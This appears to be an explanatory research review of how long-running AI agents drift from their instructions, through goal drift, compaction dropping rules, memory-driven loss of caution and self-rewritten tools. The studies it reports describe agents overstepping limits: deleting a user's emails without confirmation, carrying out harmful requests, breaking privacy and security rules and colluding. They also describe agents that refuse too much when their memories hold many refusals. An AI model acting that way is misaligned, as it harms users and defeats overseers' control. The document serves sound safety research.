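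The researchers use "persistence" to mean resistance to pressure, and they tested it in two ways. First, they began conversations with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the average for the model with the extra traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Second, they trained models to give false or dangerous medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

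| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training did little to stop the model from learning the bad medical advice, but it greatly limited how far the damage spread to other subjects. The other model in this test had not been through reinforcement learning at all, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The loophole habits that proved hard to remove support this possibility, since they suggest that reinforcement can entrench whatever it rewards, good or bad.

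These tests applied strong pressure for a short time, whereas an agent alone for years would more likely face weak pressure from millions of small decisions that never reward openness to correction. Resistance to short, strong pressure is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how fast a trait fades when nothing reinforces it.

### The cost of not learning

Freezing the weights at deployment, as the makers of most current systems do, avoids all these problems, including forgetting and loss of plasticity. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue against this for any agent that cannot learn everything it needs in advance and still receives a reward signal after deployment. A frozen agent's behaviour becomes less and less suited to its surroundings.

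They give four reasons why surroundings change. The agent's own actions alter them, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Hardware ages and seasons change. The people in charge may change what they want. And the world is too large for any training to cover, so new situations keep turning up. They accept that some programs don't need to learn, such as a draughts engine that has completely solved the game.

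Some of the best evidence on agents whose weights keep changing comes from two companies. Cursor Tab, which suggests the next piece of code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. One round of releasing a model and collecting new data takes an hour and a half to two hours. Trained this way, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, let the program that matches drivers with passengers learn from the outcomes in real time. Drivers completed millions of extra rides a year, worth more than $30 million in revenue.

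People supervised both systems. Cursor's users judge every suggestion, and Lyft's engineers ran long trials, switching the new program on and off, before they released it everywhere. The engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". The two cases show that continued learning can be beneficial with human supervision, but not whether it would be beneficial without it.

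The Antarctic controller has a reward signal of a kind, since it can count the hours of wind data it has recorded. It would need some learning to cope with worn batteries. A cautious designer might let the small forecasting network learn, because its forecasts can be checked against what happened the next day, but freeze the language model that does the planning, because a change in its honesty can't be checked that way.

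### A learner that makes its own data

In the experiments with images and languages, the researchers decided what the network would see next, regardless of its mistakes. The station's controller learns from data that its own choices produce, which can slow the correction of an error just when the error is growing. If it heats the wind instrument on 50 of the year's 100 coldest nights, it gets 50 examples of how much power the heating takes. If a bad forecast leads it to heat on only two of those nights each year, it would need 25 years to collect as many. A language model that trains on its own writing has a similar problem, because its mistakes become part of its training data.

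The ant and the maze agents did produce their own data, but the ant went back to a standard position after at most 1,000 steps, and the maze agents got a new maze after at most 200. An agent that did badly therefore had another chance to learn in the next episode. Behdin and colleagues point out that a deployed agent can never return to an earlier situation exactly as it was. If the controller drains its battery in July, it may not get another chance to learn.

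People also helped these learners. In the growing image task, Dohare and colleagues returned the network to its best recent weights before each new set of categories, using images they had set aside to identify those weights. For the ImageNet pairs, they tried many settings of continual backpropagation, ran each through 5,000 tasks, and reported the one with the highest average accuracy. The designers of a lone station would have to choose the settings before the first winter and would get only one run.

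## Experiments on drift within one long run

Freezing the weights prevents every change that training causes, but a language-model agent can still change its behaviour because its next action depends on its context, which grows with every step. Suppose the station's planner starts with one page of instructions, and after a month that page is followed by hundreds of pages of sensor readings and its own decisions. A language model is trained to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. If the planner left the wind instrument unheated on the last 40 cold nights, perhaps for good reasons at first, it may do so again because its context holds 40 examples of that choice and only one old sentence about keeping the record unbroken.

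The context also has a maximum length. When it is nearly full, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, which may leave that sentence out.

### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike and colleagues ran the first systematic test of goal drift within a single context, using their simulated stock market. Each agent managed a fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received messages that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. Investors complained about the fund's direction, and news articles reported that competitors were doing better. Once an agent had begun to drift, further articles praised the change.

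When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores, where 1 is the strongest possible drift, ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, scored above 0.9 in the profit version. A stronger prompt, with the assigned goal described as the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift.

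In a harder test, which always used the stronger prompt, the agents had to pursue profit and then return by themselves to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens) and was followed by ten scored quarters. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Its only lapse was sometimes keeping a few polluting stocks that it should have sold. The same model could therefore look very unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on the wording of its goal and the type of test.

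To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as it would if agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

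### Taking over a drifting history

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 30 quarters of the trading task, with profit as the goal. Gemini and Claude were tested both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted, but GPT-4o mini again did.

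The researchers then gave each newer model the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini mostly moved the fund even further from its goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to profit. Results for the same model often varied widely across the ten runs.

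Recovery was even harder when the history included a long period spent legitimately pursuing another goal. GPT-4o mini first pursued low emissions for 32 quarters, as instructed, and then traded for ten more quarters after it should have gone back to pursuing profit. Of the newer models that took over at that point, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones, although the prompt included an instruction to use the whole budget.

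An agent alone for years would mostly read its own records, and another experiment tested that case. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the thinking version usually switched.

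The Antarctic controller would face much the same situation if it restarted and loaded last winter's log. If the log recorded bad decisions, the planner might keep making similar ones even though its instructions were intact. The same tendency could also help, because nobody will rewrite the station's instructions and a planner that continues a good pattern keeps to its original goal. Its behaviour in the first months could therefore matter more than its later behaviour.

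How easily a model inherits drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over a history that showed drift. Obedience to the system prompt did not predict resistance to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

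### Instructions that conflict with trained values

Agents stop following some instructions much sooner than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row, in random order, with ten runs per condition. A rule in the system prompt favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite choice, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about outside auditors. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

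| Rule in the prompt | Value the comments favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on user records with names intact | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted strongly |
| Write passwords into the code | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke the rule more and more often |
| Skip repeated login checks to save time | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task |
| Remove names from user records | Usefulness of the data | Grok broke the rule knowingly in some cases; the others almost never did |
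| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Little drift |
| Repeat the login checks | Speed | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku abandoned rules that went against privacy or security, but they rarely abandoned rules that protected them. With hostile comments, GPT-5 mini broke the rule about passing on full records almost every time, but it never did so without them. In the password task, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the rule more often as the session went on even without hostile comments, though a second check suggested that these violations were mistakes rather than deliberate choices.

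In most of these cases the agent moved away from its instructions and towards values instilled by its training. Fixed weights can therefore pull an agent's behaviour towards a stable point that differs from its assigned goal. If training had made the station's planner cautious about damaging equipment, an instruction to risk the batteries for the sake of the wind record might lose its effect sooner than an instruction to protect them. The evidence is still limited, since the programs were small, the choices were somewhat contrived and all three pairs of values involved privacy or security.

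Models can also start breaking a rule when nobody argues against it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a fault in a web application after reading a file of eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every answer, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. With descriptions of 20 extra tools in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

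Failures increased with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns made no further difference. In the two models that Gamage also tested with neutral padding, the meaning of the added text accounted for at least 62% of the effect. Arike and colleagues likewise found that meaningless filler causes little drift. Rules about bullet points are trivial, and more important prohibitions might last longer. Still, anyone who checked Mistral only for the incident number would have wrongly concluded that it was following its rules.

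### What summaries leave out

Context compaction replaces old text with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone, Fortune (2026) reported. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

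Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar case 100 times. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction, but when a message prompted it to continue afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also recast the task as deleting emails.

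In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect in seven models. An agent received a rule, did a series of harmless tasks and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. The table gives the share of sessions with a violation when the agent had never received the rule, and when its software had compacted the context after it received the rule.

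| Model | No rule given | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Chen suggests that losing a rule can be worse than never having had it. The figures for DeepSeek seem to support this, with 16 violations after the rule was lost and 10 when there had never been one. But each figure for a single model comes from 27 sessions, so the difference could be chance.

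Almost all the violations came from rules missing from the summary. Agents broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it and never when the summary kept it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) more clearly separates the effect of shortening the context from the effect of omitting limits. Agents exceeded their authority 87% of the time when the summary left out the limits on what they could do, but never when they had the full context or a summary that kept those limits.

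Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models learn the general norms in training, so the norms remain in the weights when the text is gone. The planner's general caution would probably survive compaction better than what its operators had told it about the station.

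Chen forced the summaries to be very short. Increasing the limit from 15 words to 300 raised the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88%. Repeated compaction increased violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

The same loss occurs in long, realistic tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had leading models rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet use. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. More frequent compaction barely affected the quality of the work on any of three sets of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest contexts among those that compacted often enough to test. An agent can reread its half-finished program from the disk, but the rules existed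 only in the context. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

These averages give a rough idea of what would happen over years. About a third of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas fewer than 2% would have survived if every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules (0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). A rule that survives the first summary is therefore much safer in later ones. The share of rules remaining fell from two-thirds after the first summary to one-third after the tenth, a loss of about 7% each time. If the station's planner produced 20,000 tokens a day and compacted its context at 200,000, it would write about 182 summaries in five years. At a loss of 7% each time, practically no rule would last that long. Even at 1%, a rule would have only a 16% chance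 of lasting (0.99¹⁸² ≈ 0.16). Models differ widely, however, and some might keep a rule indefinitely once it was in the summary.

### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* reports more reassuring results from conversations of about eight to ten turns. It compared three smaller models with GPT-4.1, measuring at each turn how far each smaller model's probabilities for the next word diverged from GPT-4.1's. In one task, where a model played a customer dealing with a shop or an airline, the divergence stayed within a narrow band instead of growing. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 16% to 27%.

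As evidence of a restoring pull, the researchers fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next,

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ,

and found that b was always negative, so high values tended to fall. But b would also be negative if nothing pulled the model back. If each turn's divergence varied randomly around a constant average, with no connection between turns, an unusually high value would normally be followed by an ordinary one, and b would be −1. Without reminders, the fitted values were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The measurements may therefore show only that two different models word things differently from the first turn to the last. The fitted level did not always respond to reminders as expected either, since for the largest of the three models it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

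Much longer sessions also show a plateau. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, copied the context at various points, and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. Models tend to reply that they have no preferences in a fresh chat, but often name a favourite in the middle of a long session. In a session of 9,643 agent steps, this shift was already present at the first of 12 test points. It averaged 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 3, did not grow steadily, and remained after five compactions. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar shift, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context, which is much the same at step 1,000 and step 9,000. One short reminder of how to answer removed the shift, though control tests suggest that other brief interruptions might also work.

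These plateaus are compatible with the findings on lost rules, because the studies measured different things. Divergence and tone are averages over everything an agent writes. A rule may matter in only one decision out of 10,000, so losing it would hardly change such an average. Tone also depends on the current context, whereas a rule dropped from one summary is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

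The rising violations among the programming agents are harder to reconcile with a plateau. Those agents met new arguments against their rules as they worked, which might explain the rise, but divergence did not build up in another *Drift No More?* task where requests also conflicted more and more with the rules. The studies used different models and measures, so the disagreement is unresolved. Some long runs follow neither pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents that ran a simulated vending business well until they suddenly fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the context was.

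Reminders helped in most of these experiments, and a lone agent can get them from a script that copies the rules back into the context after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. In his main tests it took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted tasks. Rules in the system prompt were equally safe when the software left that prompt unchanged. But pinning works only for written rules. The station's operators could pin an order never to switch off the radio, but would miss a precaution that seemed too obvious to write down.

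## Experiments on drift carried by memories and notes

Pinning restores the operators' rules after every compaction, but a planner with a memory also rereads its own notes. Many agents now learn only through such notes, while their weights stay fixed.

### How an error outlives its session

Suppose the Antarctic planner heats the wind instrument one night in June, and the battery loses a third of its charge because one of its cells fails. The planner reviews the night and writes down the lesson that heating the wind instrument uses a third of the battery. When a new session begins on a cold night in July, the software searches the memory for notes about the wind instrument and puts the June lesson into the context, so the planner leaves the heating off. It then stores a record that the heating was off and the battery was full. In August it reads that record and writes another lesson, that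 leaving the heating off keeps the battery safe.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's use of its memory as

y = π([x; M(x)]),

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of stored items that the software retrieves for it, π is the model and y is its output. The same task can get a different response next year because M has changed, although nothing in π has.

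*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes error reproduction, in which a faulty lesson shapes an agent's actions and the records of those actions give rise to a new lesson with the same fault. Deleting the original lesson then no longer removes the error. The paper reports associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but do not prove it.

Whether such an error dies out depends on how many new faulty lessons each faulty lesson produces. Suppose a lesson guides ten nights before the planner deletes it, and each night has a 5% chance of producing a new lesson with the same fault. Each faulty lesson then produces 0.5 new ones on average, and one original mistake leads to about two faulty lessons in total before the error disappears. If the chance is 12%, each produces 1.2 on average, and the number of faulty lessons tends to grow. Nobody has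 measured how many new faulty lessons each one produces in a working agent.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose storing only raw records of what happened. For each new task, their agent can write itself a lesson from those records and discard the lesson afterwards. Across three simulated settings (household chores, online shopping and school science) and three models, this agent had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Errors can still carry over to later tasks through the records.

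### Whether memory keeps helping

An agent whose memory held mostly mistakes would perform worse. In the same household tests, an agent using ExpeL, a method that stores distilled rules, completed 7% of tasks with the model Llama-4-Scout, compared with 29% for a basic agent without this memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same method raised success from 70% to 88%. Whether a memory helps or hurts therefore depends heavily on the model that writes and reads it.

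It may also depend on how long the agent has been running. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents whose performance improved with memory, peaked and then declined. All seven published memory systems in the study fell from their peak in at least one setting. The researchers also let four models inspect, revise and delete any entry in their own memories. All four rose above their no-memory level and then declined. GLM 5.2 fell back to that level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below it. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the text did not cause the decline.

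*MemGuard* (2026) reports the opposite trend for ReasoningBank, a system that stores lessons from an agent's successes and failures. As tasks accumulated in a single memory that nobody reset, agents with ReasoningBank gradually pulled ahead of agents with no memory. Both findings could be right, since a benchmark may end while performance is still rising.

Even a useful memory can make an agent fail tasks that it could do before. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of them (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In the other 114, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better one. Agents also fail by chance, and the judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures.

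The station's operators could not solve this by checking each note for accuracy. An accurate note that the battery lost a third of its charge on a night with the heating on could still lead the planner to leave the heating off. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how agents copy the stored runs they retrieve, including the errors in them, when a new task looks similar.

### Harmless tasks and weaker caution

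A loss of caution might not show in the wind record, where a loss of skill would leave gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested whether experience of harmless tasks makes an agent less cautious. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. The agents built up memories from ordinary tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured how many they carried out, using GPT-4o as the judge.

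In one version, the agent drew all its lessons from a fixed set of tasks (812 for the web), and its memory did not change after that. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for agents that use a web browser, compliance rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three tests, which is very unlikely to be chance, though a rise of six requests out of 100 in a single model could be.

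In another version, the agent used ReasoningBank and kept adding lessons as it worked. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the models carried out with no memory, with the memory, and with extra text of the same length instead.

| Model | Web: none | Web: memory | Web: extra text | Home: none | Home: memory | Home: extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
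| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The extra text was a wordier version of the agent's standing instructions. It left compliance close to its starting level, so the content of the lessons caused the increase. (Meaningless filler had little effect in the stock-trading tests either.)

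The lessons themselves look harmless, but lessons from successful work describe how to complete tasks, and hardly any describe when not to. In one household test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a lesson about the value of "activating key components such as lighting" and two others about handling objects and breaking tasks into steps. It said all three were relevant and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet.

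Part of the household increase may have occurred because the agent learned to write valid plans rather than because it became less cautious. Three annotators examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude, they attributed 39% of the household cases to lessons that had only corrected the format of the agent's plans. On the web test, they attributed 9% of Claude's cases and none of Qwen3-235B's to such lessons.

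The standard setting was to retrieve three lessons per task. In the household tests with Qwen3-14B, agents that retrieved seven or nine carried out more harmful requests than those that retrieved one or three, although every lesson was harmless. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in the web tests.

### A plateau, or a slower slide

In the main runs, which lasted up to 269 household tasks or 106 web tasks, compliance rose sharply at first and then levelled off. No model returned to its starting level. The number of lessons retrieved per task may explain this pattern. An agent that retrieves three lessons per task has the same amount of advice in its context after 20 tasks as after 200, so most of the effect should appear as soon as the memory holds three relevant lessons.

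Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 tasks. Its rate of compliance with another set of web requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%, with minor fluctuations, and did not level off. They take this as evidence of gradual, compounding change. However, the rise is small and comes from a single run of one model. If the test used the same 657 cases as their other web experiments, three percentage points is about 20 cases. This result justifies a longer experiment, but it is too weak to predict how an agent would behave in its fifth year.

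One possible remedy is to let the agent remember its refusals too. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled which records went into memory. When the memory held only records of harmful tasks that the agent had completed, compliance kept rising. Records of refusals kept compliance down, but the agents also failed more harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. In the household tests, a mixture of the two gave intermediate results.

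The station would face the same trade-off without any harmful requests. A planner whose notes all describe finished jobs may keep working through a storm when it should stop. If its notes are full of cancelled operations, it may stop heating the instrument on nights with plenty of power.

### Four routes to misevolution

Memory is one of four parts of an agent that experience can change, along with weights, tools and workflow (the order in which the agent carries out its steps). *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful, unintended change through any of the four.

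Drift through changes to the weights was gradual. Models that trained on tasks they had created lost some of their safety at each stage, much as models did after further training on harmless instructions.

To test the effect of memory, the researchers let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of programming problems and write down its strategies. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of all harmful requests that it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

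In the tool tests, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, for which it might write a small program. A later job called for the same program in a setting where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of these later jobs, either because the program was flawed or because they used a sound one carelessly. This shows that agents reuse their own faulty tools, but not how their behaviour changes over time.

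In the workflow test, a search procedure revised an agent's sequence of steps 20 times to improve its programming. The winning sequence had the agent write three solutions separately and then choose the best. Although this looked harmless, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

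Drift through memory could also be sudden. In a customer-service simulation, an agent's answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds, then became much less safe at round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single run with few test questions, but it suggests that short experiments can miss sudden drift. Suppose each task has a one in 500 chance of teaching the agent such a lesson. A test of 100 tasks would miss it about four times in five, whereas an agent that learned from one task a night would have a 97% chance of picking it up within five years.

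The researchers also tried telling agents to treat memories as references and to decide for themselves. With this advice, the programming agent refused 66.9% of harmful requests instead of 54.4%, still far below its original 99.4%.

### A good lesson in the wrong place

The refund agent misread its reward, but an agent can also learn a correct lesson and apply it too widely. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems that they could solve either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because the tool's penalty is 0.5 larger, using it on an easy problem is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold is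 0.5/5, or 10 points. So skipping the tool is usually sensible on easy problems but often a mistake on hard ones.

The agents worked through easy problems, with their past choices and rewards in the prompt, and then took a test of hard ones. The table compares the agents at the start and end of five rounds. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool, one with pairs of better and worse answers and the other with reinforcement learning.

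| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, end | Correct, start | Correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The extra training raised tool use at first, but a short history of easy successes cancelled that increase. Han and colleagues describe the change as a tipping point, after which an agent follows its rewards instead of its training. Their figures for single agents look more like an uneven decline. For example, accuracy in the version trained on answer pairs fell to 43.3% after two rounds and rose back to 52.2% after three.

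The evidence of tipping was clearer in groups. Eight agents had to decide whether to collude, and colluders benefited only if enough agents joined in. Every agent saw what the others had done and how it had turned out. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes drew in more agents, and in one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight in three rounds. When the threshold was six or eight, the early attempts failed and collusion nearly died out. The same agents could end up with opposite habits depending on their first few results. If five stations shared their notes, a risk that happened to succeed at one might become standard practice at all of them.

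Training worked better in a bargaining game, where each agent was assigned to push a number up or down. An untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned their assigned direction more often as the six rounds went on. A Qwen3-4B trained for its role rarely did so in any round.

### Separating the agent's changes from the world's

Most of these tests ask an agent the same questions before and after it gains experience. Counting violations during a run can mislead, because the work itself can change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company. An agent that handled 1,867 of the employee's emails in order, from January 2000 to August 2001, committed more and more violations, such as leaking private information. An agent with no memory did too, because the emails grew more numerous and more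 sensitive as Enron headed for collapse.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points. They then asked an agent reading each copy the same questions, without letting it store the results. They attributed a violation to memory if the response was unsafe, an agent with no memory answered the same question safely, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. These violations became more common as memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that control a user's computer. Shuffling the order of past tasks made little difference, so the accumulated content mattered more than the sequence.

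In one of their examples, a summary creates an error that none of its sources contains. Two emails in an assistant's memory gave the severance pay of two employees, £15,000 and £25,000. The assistant summarised these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of self-evolution more generally by comparing pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model and managed a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and other records. One could rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback, while the other stayed unchanged. After a series of ordinary tasks, the researchers switched off rewriting and tested both agents on new tasks that could be completed safely.

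The researchers used an automatic search to find tasks on which the evolving agent failed and its partner did not. Across all the versions of the tasks that the search tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%), so self-evolution made failure about a third more likely. Only the evolving agent failed in 514 cases, but in 242 it passed and its partner failed. The 720 safety tests exaggerate the difference because of the search, with the evolving agents failing 316 and their partners none.

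Evolving agents also finished more of the 720 tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so their makers would have had a good reason to keep the changes. Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent rewrote a tool so that it blacked out private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. A fault like this takes effect each time the agent runs the tool, even if the agent is reasoning carefully. Faulty memories more often omitted when or where a fact applied.

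### Notes from overworked agents

An agent's notes can also carry attitudes. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) told agents that they were "Worker C" in a team of four and had them summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick acceptance. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. They also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and whether poor workers faced replacement. At the end, each agent filled in a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

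Agents that had done the thankless work expressed less faith in the system they worked under and agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, but agents in the same group gave very similar answers, so even a small shift stood out. In Claude, which changed the most, the largest gap between the groups was 0.6 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average overworked Claude was more critical than about 73% of those with the easy job. Pay, manners and threats made no large difference.

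In a 320-session follow-up, the agents wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents received these notes and did the easy version of the job. According to *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, those with notes from overworked agents gave more critical survey answers on average, though they had not been overworked themselves. The notes shifted the answers even though they seldom mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions.

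The experiment did not test whether the notes changed the next agents' behaviour, such as by making them work less carefully, break rules or resist instructions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned of arbitrary rules and "the feeling of having no voice", but advised its reader to "simply execute the task as given". An agent that followed this advice might have sounded bitter in a survey and behaved exactly as before. The researchers plan to test conduct in later work. They also saw signs that some agents knew they were in an experiment, and they accept that the models may have been playing the part of a frustrated worker, which is a familiar figure in the models' training text.

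Zhao and Shao and their colleagues did measure conduct, and they found that ordinary working notes can change it. Notes about hardship could plausibly do the same, but this remains a guess. A lone station has no manager to reject its work, so the nearest equivalent might be a transmitter that reports the same failure every night for five years, while the agent adds to its complaint in each night's note.

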